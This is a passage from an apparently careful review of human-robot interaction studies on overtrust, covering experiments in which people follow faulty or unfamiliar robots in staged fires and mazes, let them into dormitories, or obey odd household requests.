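Salem and colleagues asked participants to explain their decisions and sorted the answers into three categories, which could overlap. Twenty-six of the 40 (65%) wrote that they were just following instructions, which the researchers called "autopilot mode". One of them "thought it was odd but did not question the decision, followed instructions". Eight (20%) mentioned the experiment or wrote that they would not normally act this way. Six (15%) expressed regret, including one who felt in hindsight that the letters should not have gone in the bin.

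As Salem and colleagues acknowledge, the 20% is probably too low, since they never directly asked participants whether they had complied because they were in an experiment. In interviews, some participants admitted they would have done anything the robot asked because the novelty absorbed them. Some thought of the robot as an extension of the researcher or programmer. A few brought up Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks. Washburn and colleagues write that nobody gave the robot's authority as a reason, but this is hard to reconcile with the mentions of Milgram, or with the participant who "felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions".

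Whether any of this compliance is overtrust depends on what people believed. Someone who thinks the researchers have planned the whole visit, and would not let a stranger destroy anything important, is trusting the university and may judge the robot accurately. Some participants, though, seemed to overrate the robot itself, like the one who would expect a robot "to always give me the right answer and the right thing".

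A reviewer of the original paper also objected that trust requires a person to have something at stake, and the visitor in this story had very little. The letters, the plant and the account all belonged to the friend, so a visitor who complied was being careless with someone else's property. Definitions of trust in this field concern a person's own risk, and it is not clear that they cover this case.

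### Acts that can and cannot be undone

The robot's faults made no clear difference to compliance, but the kind of request did. Salem and colleagues found that people were significantly less willing to comply with requests that had irrevocable effects than with requests that had revocable ones, which a person can reverse afterwards.

A visitor can undo throwing away the letters by taking them out and apologising before someone empties the bin, but nobody can get orange juice back out of soil. The laptop request is harder to classify. A visitor can log out and close the lid but cannot forget what was on the screen, and the friend has to change the password to make the account private again.

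People can sensibly go along with a robot they doubt when the result can be undone. If the friend can retrieve the letters, a mistake does little harm, so the risk stays small even when the robot is quite likely to be wrong. Seeing the robot fail should therefore matter most for irrevocable requests. Testing this would take far more than 40 people, because the experiment would have to compare the effect of seeing the robot fail on irrevocable requests with its effect on reversible ones.

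The Hertfordshire result is only a first indication that people's compliance depends on reversibility. It rests on four requests, made in sequence, that also differ in other ways. The letters might have been junk mail, and looking up a recipe makes sense for someone about to cook lunch, but there is no obvious reason to give a plant orange juice. People may have balked at the juice because it seemed pointless or cruel to the plant, and either reason would produce the same pattern.

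Accounts of the laptop request also conflict. A later paper on robots in student dormitories reports that the Hertfordshire participants refused every task that breached digital privacy. Salem and colleagues, who ran the experiment and are therefore the better authority on it, write that participants followed instructions that would have led to "damaged property and breaches of privacy".

The only direct replication seems to be a student project at Carnegie Mellon University, run during a local rise in COVID cases. *Would You Trust a (Partially) (Faulty) Robot?*, by Kannan, Yu and colleagues, used a Fetch, a one-armed wheeled robot that a hidden student drove from about 30 feet away. Participants asked the robot to bring them soap, a water bottle and an apple, and then asked where each item belonged. For one group, the robot got everything right. For another, it brought the wrong items and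 pointed to absurd places, such as the fridge for the soap. For a third, it made two mistakes and then got the last item right.

People complied about equally often in the correct and faulty groups, and their trust ratings did not differ significantly. The group whose robot improved gave it the highest ratings. These results are weak evidence, because the group averages Kannan and colleagues report are all whole numbers or multiples of a third, which suggests about three people per group. Their observations of behavior are more useful. Participants with a faultier robot hesitated more and often looked to the students running the study for confirmation. They were particularly reluctant to throw a full bottle of dish soap in the trash. Kannan and colleagues attribute this to the act seeming irrevocable, but soap is as easy to take out of a bin as letters are, so the waste may have bothered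 participants more.

### Books in the trash

In an older experiment, reported in *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and colleagues, 2011), a robot also asked people to throw away things they would normally keep, in this case books. People were more likely to do so when the robot was in the room with them than when they saw it over video.

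This experiment tests what a robot's physical presence adds to a request. Its robot was not faulty, so the study can't show whether people tolerate errors, although writers on overtrust often cite it next to the Hertfordshire one. But if people find it easier to ignore a robot on a screen, other studies that use videos or written descriptions will tend to underestimate how many people would comply with a real one. Nayyar and Wagner's on-screen and physical evacuations differed in the same direction.

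### A robot at the dormitory door

The Hertfordshire participants all knew they were in a study. Booth, Tompkin and colleagues avoided this problem in *Piggybacking Robots* (2017) by testing people who had not signed up for one. On evenings in March 2016, they placed a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, at the locked entrances of two Harvard dormitories. As someone approached, it greeted them and asked them to let it in. If they walked on towards the door, it added "Please!" A hidden operator drove the robot and typed its lines.

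Piggybacking means letting an unauthorised person, or here a robot, follow someone through a secure door. Signs at every entrance told residents not to allow it, and less than a week before the study Harvard had emailed students a warning about thieves who got in this way. The university had also received several bomb threats in the previous four years. The robot carried a camera and could not prove that it was allowed inside. The door closed too quickly for the robot to follow someone in unaided, so a person had to hold it open or press the wheelchair button.

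The researchers ran 72 trials with 108 people, 47 of them alone and the rest in groups of two to five. In some trials the robot was already inside and asked to be let out. In others it had a box of cookies and the branding of a fictional food-delivery company, Robot Grub, and said it was making a delivery.

| What the robot asked | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot, to be let out | 4 of 10 | 1 of 1 |
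| Plain robot, to be let in | 3 of 16 | 10 of 14 |
| Robot with cookies, to be let in | 16 of 21 | 8 of 10 |

Most people on their own did not let the plain robot in. The security warnings may not explain this, because most also did not let it out, when there was no obvious threat to the building. The difference between 40% and 19% was not statistically significant, and was unlikely to be with only 26 people. Booth had expected people to see the robot as a security threat, according to *automaton we trust*, a report by Harvard's engineering school. Many people told the researchers that they did not know what the robot was for and saw no harm in leaving it alone, so they may have ignored it as they would someone handing out leaflets.

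Carrying cookies gave the robot a purpose and raised the share of individuals who let it in from 19% to 76%, but hardly changed the share of groups that did. Almost everyone who met the robot with cookies thought it was delivering them, and nobody mentioned being unsure of its purpose. This is the study's most useful finding for a would-be intruder, because a box and a logo cost very little.

Groups let the plain robot in 71% of the time, compared with 19% for individuals. Part of the difference is that a group has more people who might open the door. Most of the groups were pairs, and if two people each had a 19% chance of opening the door and decided independently, the robot would get in 34% of the time. The actual rate was about twice that, so being with others probably made people bolder as well. Booth and colleagues suggest that group members felt reassured by one another and kept their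 doubts to themselves. Groups also tended to laugh and talk about how strange or cool the robot was. In one group, someone asked the robot whether it had "swipe", meaning a card for the door. The robot only repeated its request, and the group let it in.

### Thinking of a bomb and opening the door

In 15 of the 72 trials, people mentioned that the robot might be a bomb. They helped it in 13 of these (87%), compared with 29 of the other 57 (51%). Booth and colleagues call this difference a trend because the p-value was 0.078. The finding is one of the most quoted in research on overtrust, and it seems alarming because these people had identified the danger themselves.

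The way the researchers collected answers would produce more mentions of bombs among people who helped the robot than among those who refused, even if both groups had worried equally. Some people mentioned a bomb while talking to the robot, but others did so only in the interview afterwards. The researchers asked people who had helped what concerns or hesitations they had had, which invited them to list even slight worries. They asked people who had refused why they had not let the robot in, which a single reason could answer. People also declined the interview in 18 trials, and so had little chance to mention a bomb.

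The results therefore don't establish that thinking of a bomb made anyone more likely to open the door. But in 13 trials, people let the robot through and also mentioned a possible bomb, either at the time or minutes later. Booth and colleagues did not think these people were joking. They suggest that people in a dormitory with guards and staff may assume somebody else will deal with a threat. A simpler possibility is that people thought a bomb was conceivable but very unlikely. If so, they were right, because very few unfamiliar robots would carry a bomb, and this one didn't.

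Booth and colleagues count every successful entry as overtrust. That rule is reasonable for security, but too broad for judging what people believed. One person let the robot in only to share a video of it on Snapchat, which is compliance without trust. The study also didn't compare the robot with a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, so a stranger carrying a box of cookies might have gotten into the dormitory as often as the robot did.

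### Personal secrets and winnings

The requests at Hertfordshire could harm the friend, and those at Harvard could harm everyone in the building. Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) tested requests that could harm the participant in *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving up information or access, for example by calling them and pretending to be from their bank. The researchers had iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, follow the same steps as a human social engineer.

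In a study by Aroyo and colleagues, a robot first asked each participant private questions of the sort that social engineers use to collect personal details. It then gave the participant reliable clues in a treasure hunt. After the hunt, when the participant had won some money, the robot suggested gambling it. The study found that people tended to build rapport and trust with the robot, and that they disclosed sensitive information, went along with its suggestions and gambled.

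This robot worked well throughout the hunt, so trusting its clues was justified. But knowing where the treasure was hidden did not make it a good judge of a gamble, and a participant who took its betting advice because its clues had been good extended trust in one function to the whole machine. People at Hertfordshire may have done the opposite and kept the robot's bad driving separate from its requests, but in both cases participants ended up doing what the robot asked.

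However, gambling is weaker evidence than it looks. The participants had just won the money, and people often take risks with a windfall that they would not take with their wages. Some would presumably have gambled without encouragement. The private answers are stronger evidence, because the robot asked for them before it had helped with anything.

### Requests that people turned down

People are more guarded about personal documents, at least when they only have to imagine the request. In *More Than Trust*, Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) showed 46 people videos of an unfamiliar robot making a request and asked whether they would comply. In one video, the robot asked the viewer to place a driving licence or other identification on its back. Only 38% said they would do so for a low, box-shaped robot, and 25% for a taller one with a partly human shape. In another, the robot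 claimed that a cleaning robot had malfunctioned and asked the viewer to unplug its internet cable. For this request, 88% said they would comply with the box-shaped robot and 66% with the taller one.

A separate group of 50 people answered similar questions online. Of these, 26% would have handed over their identification, close to the figures from the videos, but only 32% would have unplugged the cable. These were different people and they saw no video, so it isn't clear why the cable figure was so much lower. The reluctance to hand over identification seems more reliable because it appeared in both groups. Weerawardhana and colleagues argue that the identification request is the best of their scenarios for studying trust, since people saw a risk in it and felt free to refuse. In their fire scenario, 94% of the online group would have followed the robot, and some explained that they had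 no other option.

These responses are what people said they would do, and people are poor at predicting how they will act when a robot is in front of them. Participants in the treasure hunt gave personal information to a robot that was in the room. They had also agreed to spend time with it, whereas the robot in the videos arrived unannounced. Either difference could explain why people answered the first robot but mostly said they would refuse the second.

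Washburn and colleagues tested people in person with a physical robot in a university library in Nevada, and they report that nobody overtrusted it. Students followed a delivery robot to three stops and left a package at each. On one route, the last stop was an emergency exit with a sign warning that an alarm would sound. Nobody opened the door, even when the robot waited there for a full minute. All three people who saw the robot nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning, and one ran back to the start to report it.

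The robot at the emergency exit only beeped and never asked anyone to open the door, so the students had no request to refuse. Most of them reasonably concluded that they should leave the package on the floor. In a separate test at another door, people did not understand what to do until the robot asked them aloud to open it.

An earlier stop on the route, outside a common room that students described as private, is more informative. There they had to decide whether to carry the robot's package in. When the packages were unlabelled, nine of 11 individuals left theirs on the floor outside, while both pairs of friends went in. When the packages had an office holder's name on them, five of seven individuals went in. As at Harvard, people on their own held back until they could see a purpose, unlike most people with company.

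### How the requests compare

The experiments differ in almost everything that might affect whether a person complies. In the table, "partly" means a person could reverse the act but not all of its effects.

| Request | Had the robot failed? | Could people undo it? | Who would bear the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw away letters | In one condition | Yes, for a while | The friend |
| Pour juice on a plant | In one condition | No | The friend |
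| Use a friend's account | In one condition | Partly | The friend |
| Put books in the trash | No | Yes | The books' owner |
| Let a robot into a dormitory | No | Partly | All the residents |
| Answer private questions | No | No | The participant |
| Gamble winnings | No | No | The participant |
| Hand over identification | No | Partly | The participant |

Only the Hertfordshire requests and their small replication can provide evidence about tolerance of errors. The other requests show how readily people comply with a robot they have no particular reason to doubt. Given that baseline, many of the 27 people who poured the juice would probably have done so for a robot that worked perfectly, so their compliance doesn't necessarily mean they overlooked the faults.

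People seem less willing to comply when they would bear the loss themselves, though the evidence is mixed. They were willing to risk a friend's letters but reluctant to part with their own identification, as self-interest would predict. But in the treasure hunt, people gave up their own information and risked their own money. They had been given that money only minutes earlier, however, and may not have thought of giving up the information as a loss.

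Refusing was easiest at the dormitory, where residents could walk past the robot. One avoided it altogether by using another door about 20 metres away. This ease may explain why individuals turned the plain robot down so often. Refusing was physically just as easy at Hertfordshire, where a visitor had only to leave the juice alone, but it was socially harder because the visitor had volunteered for a study and might have felt that refusing would spoil it. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* reports that about half of its participants continued a tedious task at a robot's direction even after saying they wanted to stop.

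One way to reduce this pressure is to make the request when the study appears to be over. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), participants finished a task on a computer and were told that the experiment was complete. While they waited for their credits, a robot 95 or 132 centimetres tall came in carrying a tablet with an invitation to fill in a 300-question questionnaire. As far as they knew, agreeing wouldn't help them finish the experiment. But the request was harmless and took only time. A faulty robot that asked for something destructive at the same moment would be a better test of overtrust than the Hertfordshire visit.

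Apart from the imagined bomb, none of these requests could have seriously harmed the person who complied. Salem and colleagues worry about a person with dementia whose malfunctioning robot repeats a reminder to take the same dose of medicine. Taking the extra dose could not be undone, and any harm would fall on the person who took it, which ought to make people careful. But the reminder would also seem ordinary, and a person who does not recognise a request as odd has no reason to hesitate.

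## Whether seeing a robot's errors reduces compliance

At Hertfordshire, the home robot's faults lowered visitors' opinion of it without clearly changing what they did, and everyone in the main fire experiment followed the robot, whether or not it had got lost. People are much more willing to abandon a robot after one mistake when they see it on a screen. Robinette and colleagues' online maze experiments recorded what people chose, why they chose it, and whether they said they trusted the robot.

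### One failure in a maze

Both experiments counted only people who had accepted the robot in the first maze, 30 for each kind of guidance. In the bonus version, 85% of the 106 participants accepted it. In the emergency version, 70% of 129 did, and many who declined said they would not trust a machine with their survival. The experiments had therefore excluded the wariest people before the robot made any mistake.

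In the bonus version, self-reported trust fell by 53% among people the robot had guided badly. When deciding whether to use it in the second maze, 24 of these 60 people reported trusting it, compared with 24 of the 30 it had guided well. Yet 42 of the 60 (70%) used it again, compared with 25 of the 30 (83%). This 13-point difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17), but because the groups were small, the data are also compatible with a true drop of about 30 points.

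The order of events may exaggerate the contrast. People chose a guide after seeing one failure, but they answered the trust question after the second maze, where the same robot had failed again. They did seem able to distinguish their trust when choosing the robot from their trust when answering, since after the first maze, where the robot failed, at least 85% still said they had trusted it when they chose it.

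In the emergency version, self-reported trust again fell by 53%, but behaviour changed too. Only 31 of 60 people (52%) went back to a robot that had failed, compared with 29 of 30 (97%) for a robot that had not. A difference this large between the two experiments is unlikely to be chance. One likely cause is that the same failure had worse consequences. A detour that only used up the dollar in the bonus version exceeded the time limit in the emergency version, so anyone who stayed with the robot "died". Almost everyone who died in the first maze vowed to survive the second.

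Robinette and colleagues expected incorrect guidance to damage trust more than circuitous guidance, but found no significant difference in either experiment. Across both, 36 of 60 people returned to the robot that had taken detours and 37 of 60 to the one that had stopped in a corner with no exit. The researchers conclude that people care that a robot failed, not how it failed. In the emergency version, though, both failures left almost no chance of getting out in time, so people had little reason to treat them differently.

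### Why people went back to the robot

Participants explained their choices in writing. The table leaves out rarer and unclear answers, and some people in the emergency version gave more than one reason.

| Reason for using the failed robot again | Bonus version (42 people) | Emergency version (31 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | 15 | 13 |
| Better than going alone | 9 | 8 |
| Expected it to do better this time | 6 | 6 |
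| Had not noticed that it did badly | 6 | 2 |

Curiosity was about as common in the emergency as when a dollar was at stake, which counts somewhat against the idea that high stakes make people act on their trust. Of the eight curious people in the emergency who had followed the circuitous robot, five also said they trusted it. The closer match between behaviour and reported trust in that experiment may be partly due to people like these five, who were mainly curious but also ticked "agree".

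Following the robot because it seemed better than no help made more sense in the bonus experiment than in the emergency one. In the bonus experiment, eight of the nine people who gave this reason had followed the circuitous robot, which did eventually reach the exit. In the emergency experiment, all eight who gave it had followed the robot that stopped in the wrong corner, even though the instructions had told them that about half of people survived without a robot and that people with a bad one typically did not. Someone who had struggled in the practice maze might still doubt that they would be in the half that survived, but otherwise this is about as clear a case of overtrust as either experiment produced.

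Of the people who gave up on the robot, 15 of the 18 in the bonus version and 25 of the 29 in the emergency said they did so because it had performed poorly.

### The simulated office and the real corridor

In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner tested a sequence closer to a real emergency, where people don't get a separate screen for accepting or declining a guide. The 2016 fire experiment later copied this sequence. The simulated robot took 56 people straight to the meeting room and led 58 through and around another room first. On arrival, participants had to say whether it had done a good job. In the first group, 55 said yes, as did 21 in the second, so more than a third of the people who had seen the detour were satisfied with the robot.

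Then a message announced a fire alarm. Participants had 30 seconds to get out by any path, and knew that their choice would not affect their payment. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, but they could also use a marked exit about as close or go back to the entrance. The robot was followed by 71% of participants after it had guided them directly, compared with 24% after it had taken a circuitous route. Self-reported trust differed by nearly the same amount, 66% against 21%. These figures come from the versions in which the robot did not try to repair trust.

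| Experiment | Followed after good guidance | Followed after bad guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a bonus, on screen | 25 of 30 (83%) | 42 of 60 (70%) |
| Maze with an emergency, on screen | 29 of 30 (97%) | 31 of 60 (52%) |
| Office fire, on screen | 40 of 56 (71%) | 14 of 58 (24%) |
| Office fire, in a building | 13 of 13 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

The small sample in the physical experiment does not explain the contrast in the last two rows. If only 24% of people would follow a robot after a detour, the chance of all 13 doing so would be about one in 100 million. Something about the building changed what people did, and there are several possible explanations.

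One possible explanation is the robot's physical presence. People find it harder to ignore a machine in the same room, as Bainbridge and colleagues found when a robot asked people to throw away books. Compliance after good guidance was also higher in the building, so the robot's presence may have raised compliance overall, leaving it too high for the detour to make a visible difference.

Smoke may increase compliance because it makes other routes harder to see and the way back less attractive. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach (2021), in *The Development of Overtrust*, suggest that real danger may also increase reliance, because a frightened person can shift responsibility to the robot. But in the maze experiments, people were more likely to stop relying on a failed robot when a character's life was at stake. Imagining danger at home may be quite unlike smelling smoke, so the effect of fear on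 compliance remains unclear.

People in the mazes also had time to reflect, because they chose before the clock started and could see the typical outcome of each option. This can't be the whole explanation, because people in the simulated office had only 30 seconds and rejected the faulty robot even more often.

The screen experiments also made it clear that participants had a choice. In the mazes, they could choose whether to use the robot, and in the office experiment, they were told they could take any path. In the building, the researchers had said they were testing how well the robot guided people, and once the alarm sounded, they didn't tell participants they could take any path.

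The most important difference is probably whether people knew of another way out. In the simulated office, an exit sign was in view when the robot pointed elsewhere. Across all versions of that experiment, 149 people did not follow the robot, of whom 126 (85%) went to the nearby marked exit and 11 went back to the entrance. In the smoky corridor, few people noticed the exit sign. An error gives people a reason to look for another way out, but they can't act on that reason if they don't see one. Nayyar and Wagner's simulation fits this account, because a robot seemed to lose more followers after a mistake when a crowd was showing another way. However, none of these experiments changed one feature at a time, and Robinette and colleagues leave open whether the simulated office or the staged fire is closer to a real emergency.

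### Severe errors and early errors

In *A matter of consequences*, Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues tested whether the seriousness of a robot's errors matters. They analysed the answers of 154 people who had gone through an illustrated online story about living with a humanoid robot called Jace. In one version, Jace did ten household tasks perfectly. In the other four versions, it made three errors, did four tasks well and then made three more errors. The small errors included picking the wrong puzzle piece and leaving a drink out of reach. The big ones included putting a phone in the toaster to charge it and bringing a dishwashing tablet instead of paracetamol.

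The story ended with a fire in the kitchen. Participants could leave it to Jace, deal with it alone, fight it together with Jace, or get out and call the fire brigade. Their choices depended on which errors, if any, they had seen (p = 0.001). People who had seen no errors left the fire to Jace more often than chance would predict. Those who had seen big errors at both the start and end of the story chose to deal with it alone more often and to work with Jace less often. They were no less likely than average to leave the fire to Jace, so big errors seem mainly to have put people off cooperating. Jace gave no instruction in this scene, so the choice measures willingness to rely on a robot and only indirectly measures compliance.

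In *Investigating human perceptions of trust and social cues in robots*, Rossi (2020) reports that trust also varied with the risk of the task. People trusted a robot almost blindly when a mistake would have mild consequences, but those who met a robot with social behaviour did not trust its suggestions in a riskier task.

The evidence on timing is much weaker. Rossi and colleagues conclude that errors do more damage at the start of an interaction, but in the online story neither group that saw big and small errors in a mixed order stood out statistically. The conclusion relies on six people who each visited a robot in the Hertfordshire Robot House six times over three weeks. The robot made its big errors on the first day for three of them and on the last day for the other three. When it then reported a fire in the garage, two of the people who had seen late errors let it handle the fire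 and the third wanted to help, while none of those who had seen early errors chose to involve it. With two groups of three, even a perfect split gives a p-value of 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

The result is still suggestive because the people who relied on the robot had seen its worst mistakes that same day. Five good visits may have outweighed those mistakes. In the 2016 fire experiment, the robot made its detour at the start, when an error should have harmed trust the most, and everyone still followed the robot.

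### Repeated errors and errors the robot notices

A robot that repeats one mistake might seem worse than one that makes different mistakes, or it might seem more predictable. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six shape puzzles with a one-armed robot that failed during the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or failed to grip a piece and carried on as if holding it. Eighteen people saw the same kind of failure three times, and the other 36 saw each kind once.

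Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the first, faultless puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. It did not fall significantly further with later failures, and it did not differ significantly between people who saw repeated failures and those who saw varied ones (p = 0.36). Varied failures made the robot seem less intelligent than repeated ones after the second failure, but this difference had disappeared by the third.

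People rated the misplaced piece and the failed grip as more severe than the freeze, and severe failures lowered trust more. The preceding failure also affected trust. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that a severe failure lowers trust most when it follows a mild one, because it contradicts an expectation that the robot is basically sound. Their test for that combination was not significant, so the data support a general effect of the preceding failure more than an effect of this specific sequence.

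The robot also showed different levels of awareness of its failures. It either carried on regardless, said that something might have gone wrong, or named the fault and, where possible, corrected it. After a misplaced piece or a failed grip, people trusted the robot more if it showed any awareness, and a vague admission raised trust about as much as a full one. After a freeze, showing awareness made no difference, perhaps because many people had taken the pause for normal processing. Each admission came with an apology, so the experiment can't separate the effect of showing awareness from the effect of apologising.

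Flook, Shrinah and colleagues, in *On the Impact of Different Types of Errors on Trust*, found no such benefit. In their first study, 100 people assembled a toy car under a robot's direction. The robot either knocked parts off the table or gave a wrong instruction, and then either acknowledged the error or left that to the experimenter. Neither the type of error nor the acknowledgement made a significant difference. However, someone always corrected the problem, whereas the unaware robot in the puzzle study left people wondering what to do. A robot that shows it is aware of its error may help largely by telling people what happens next.

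The same study compared all the faulty robots with a faultless one. Trust ratings were lower after an error (p = 0.03), but people were about as willing to work with a faulty robot again as with the faultless one, whether in a factory, an office, a home or a care role. Because the study tested five outcomes, a single p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence. In a second study with 60 people, participants walked closer to a robot that had knocked over a pile of objects than to one that had not. This mostly shows that distance is hard to interpret, since treating it as a measure of trust would mean the accident increased trust.

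The puzzle study and the toy study add detail about ratings, but neither measured whether people obeyed the robot less after an error.

### When the instruction concerns a different task

If people judge a robot's functions separately, errors should reduce compliance most when the later instruction involves the same task as the error. The results from the mazes and the simulated office fit that prediction, as do those from the Hertfordshire requests, which had little to do with the robot's driving. The results from the fire in the building do not fit, because people followed the robot even after it had failed at guiding.

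Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested how errors carry over from one task to another. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog, controlled by a hidden operator, to search an outdoor area for cubes bearing parts of a code. For half the students the dog found useful cubes, and for the other half it mostly failed. The dog was also either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student around, danced when they found a useful cube and hung its head when they didn't. The inattentive dog kept its distance and ignored them.

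Each student then solved nine visual reasoning puzzles. The dog recommended an answer to each by standing next to it, and five of its recommendations were wrong. Manor and colleagues counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog. Students copied an incompetent dog less if it had been inattentive than if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). The attentive but incompetent dog influenced students about as much as the competent ones did. Across the attentive and inattentive conditions together, the dog's errors in the search had no significant effect on copying.

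Seeing a robot's errors can reduce compliance on an unrelated task, but here it did so only when the robot had nothing else in its favour, and the evidence is borderline. The amount of copying is also hard to interpret, because a student guessing at random among four answers would match the dog a quarter of the time, and no group solved the puzzles without it. Comparisons between the groups avoid this problem because all of them faced the same puzzles.

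### Whether a pleasant manner makes up for errors

The questionnaires in the robot dog study showed the same result more strongly. Incompetence reduced students' trust a good deal if the dog was inattentive but very little if it was attentive. In interviews, 68% of the students with an attentive, incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose incompetent dog had ignored them. Some saw the dog's attention as a sign of sophistication and others sympathised with its mistakes (one said "It was like me"), but neither is a good reason to accept its answer to a reasoning puzzle.

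A pilot study at the University of Plymouth suggests the opposite. In *Friendly but Faulty*, Giorgi, Tirotto and colleagues (2022) had a small humanoid robot tell 17 people, most of them over 60, which of two food supplements to take. The robot was warm with some participants, offering a handshake and commenting on their mood, and polite but impersonal with others. In the error condition, it pointed to the night-time pill when the daytime one was due, then corrected itself.

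Without an error, the warm robot scored 4.11 out of 5 for trust and the cold one 3.33. With an error, they scored 3.12 and 3.11. Warmth seemed to increase trust only when the robot made no errors. But each average comes from three to six people, and only three of the seven who met the warm robot shook its hand. One of those three disliked its cold, hard fingers. The seriousness of the task might also explain the difference from the robot dog, since people may forgive a robot more easily for missing a cube than for mixing up their pills. A mistake could not hurt anyone in either study, as the Plymouth participants were told not to swallow anything.

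The robot dog study has the larger sample and measured behaviour, so its result deserves more weight for now. If that result holds, a designer could make people more likely to follow a faulty robot without improving the robot.

### How good experience builds trust

Most robots in use work most of the time, and a long run without errors can also undo the effect of an early one. Ullrich and colleagues asked 110 people to imagine a 28-day safari while a robot fed their cat at home. Each day they chose between an outing in the jungle and a dull drive to a village from which they could check on the cat. The robot worked perfectly for three weeks, then failed on three consecutive days in the fourth. The cat could survive two and a half days without food.

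Average trust rose from 5.0 out of 10 before the trip to 7.2 after one week and 7.8 after three. Over the same three weeks, checks fell from 3.2 to 2.3 a week. Checking every other day, or about 3.5 times a week, would have been enough to save the cat whatever happened, but 64 of the 110 cats died.

It is reasonable to trust a feeder that has worked for 21 days, but if the risk were the same each day, that record would still be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% a day. The feeder worked equally well for everyone in the study, so boredom with the drive may also explain part of the fall in checks.

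Before they left, half of the participants had watched a video of the robot getting a feeding wrong. This lowered their initial trust to 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who had seen it work. After a week in which the robot worked well, the ratings were closer, at 6.8 and 7.6. The video had no significant effect on how often people checked or how many cats died. Seeing a failure in a demonstration may affect people less than a failure that has consequences for them, and here the participants' own experience soon outweighed the video.

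### When errors lower compliance

Errors lower people's ratings of a robot in most experiments large enough to detect the change. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies from 1996 to 2010 and found that a robot's performance was more closely associated with trust (r = 0.34) than characteristics of the person or the surroundings were.

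Compliance is less predictable. It fell sharply in the emergency maze and the simulated office, where three conditions held. People knew of another way out and felt free to take it, they stood to lose something by following the robot again, and they were deciding about the same job it had just done badly. Where errors made little or no measurable difference, at least one condition was missing. The bonus maze put only a dollar at stake. The Hertfordshire requests had little to do with the robot's driving, and the friend would have borne the loss. In the smoky corridor, few people had noticed the marked exit. The pet feeder met all three conditions, but its good service soon made up for the bad demonstration.

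The robot dog is an exception, since its errors reduced its influence somewhat in an unrelated task with nothing at stake, at least when it was inattentive. Both sharp drops happened on a screen, and that simpler explanation fits almost as well as these conditions, which come from comparing experiments after the fact. A staged fire in which participants know they may leave by any exit would help decide between the two explanations. If people still followed a robot that had just got lost, its physical presence would be the better explanation.

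## Why people comply with a robot they have seen fail

None of the 13 people who had watched the robot get lost refused to follow it in the fire, although the risk model of Wagner and colleagues predicted that they would refuse. Wagner and colleagues concede this conflict and suggest several reasons why people might have followed anyway, and critics of the experiment have added others. More than one reason could apply to the same person, and no experiment so far has separated them. But the reasons imply different behavior, so the results from the mazes, the simulated office and the odd requests are evidence for some and against others.

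### Weighing the risk

In the model, a person relies on a robot if the risk is below a threshold, which is how much risk of that kind they will take at that moment. The risk is the probability that the robot fails times the loss from a failure, which is how much worse off the person is relying on a robot that fails than on one that does its job.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that following a good robot out of the fire is worth 12 to someone, following a bad one is worth 0, and leaving by the known door is worth 6. (Wagner's slides use the same values for the trust fall.) The possible loss is 12, so the risk is 12 × *p*, where *p* is the probability that the robot fails. With a risk threshold of 6, this person should stop following once failure seems more likely than not. The known door also becomes the better choice at that point, because following is worth 12 × (1 − *p*) on average, which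 is less than 6 when *p* is above one half. A more cautious person with a threshold of 3 would stop once *p* passed one quarter, and someone with a threshold above 12 would never stop.

The table applies the threshold of 6 to four people with different beliefs. All the numbers are invented.

| What the person believes | Loss | Chance of failure | Risk | Follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot is a good guide | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | Yes |
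| The robot is a bad guide | 12 | 60% | 7.2 | No |
| The robot got lost, but that has no bearing on fire exits | 12 | 10% | 1.2 | Yes |
| The robot is a bad guide, but there is only a 5% chance that the fire is real | 0.6 | 60% | 0.36 | Yes |

The first two rows show what Wagner and colleagues expected of the two groups in 2016. Both groups followed the robot, as did most people in the follow-up studies. Wagner and colleagues conclude that the decision to trust is "not as simple as our framework describes".

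How badly the model fails depends on how much one detour should change a person's estimate of how often the robot fails. A person might start out as confident as if they had seen the robot fail on one of ten trips. After watching it fail once more, they would have a record of two failures in eleven trips, or 18%, and a risk of about 2.2. It would take nine failures in a row to push their estimate past one half, so such a person could follow the robot into the smoke, as the model predicts. But by the same reasoning, one detour should have had little effect in the simulated office, where it cut the share of followers from 71% to 24%. This explanation fits both results only if people start with far more confidence in a physical robot than in one on a screen.

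The threshold is another reason the model is hard to refute. Wagner and colleagues did not measure their participants' attitudes to risk beforehand, so one can explain anyone who follows a bad robot by assuming afterward that they had a high threshold. The formula also leaves out the value of the alternative. If smoke made the known door seem worth 1 instead of 6, following a robot with a 60% chance of failure would be the better bet, since it is worth 4.8 on average. But the risk would still be 7.2, so under the model only a higher threshold could justify following.

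The maze results fit the model better, since people gave up on a failed robot more often when a character's life was at stake than when a dollar was. To test the model in a building, researchers would have to ask each participant, shortly before the alarm, how likely the robot was to go wrong. They would also have to measure how much physical danger each participant tolerates, because Wagner and colleagues think a person can be willing to risk money but cautious about other kinds of loss. If the model is right, people should refuse to follow the robot when the risk exceeds what they tolerate. Asking about failure might itself make people doubt the robot, so half of the participants should not be asked.

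### Crediting the robot with knowledge people lack

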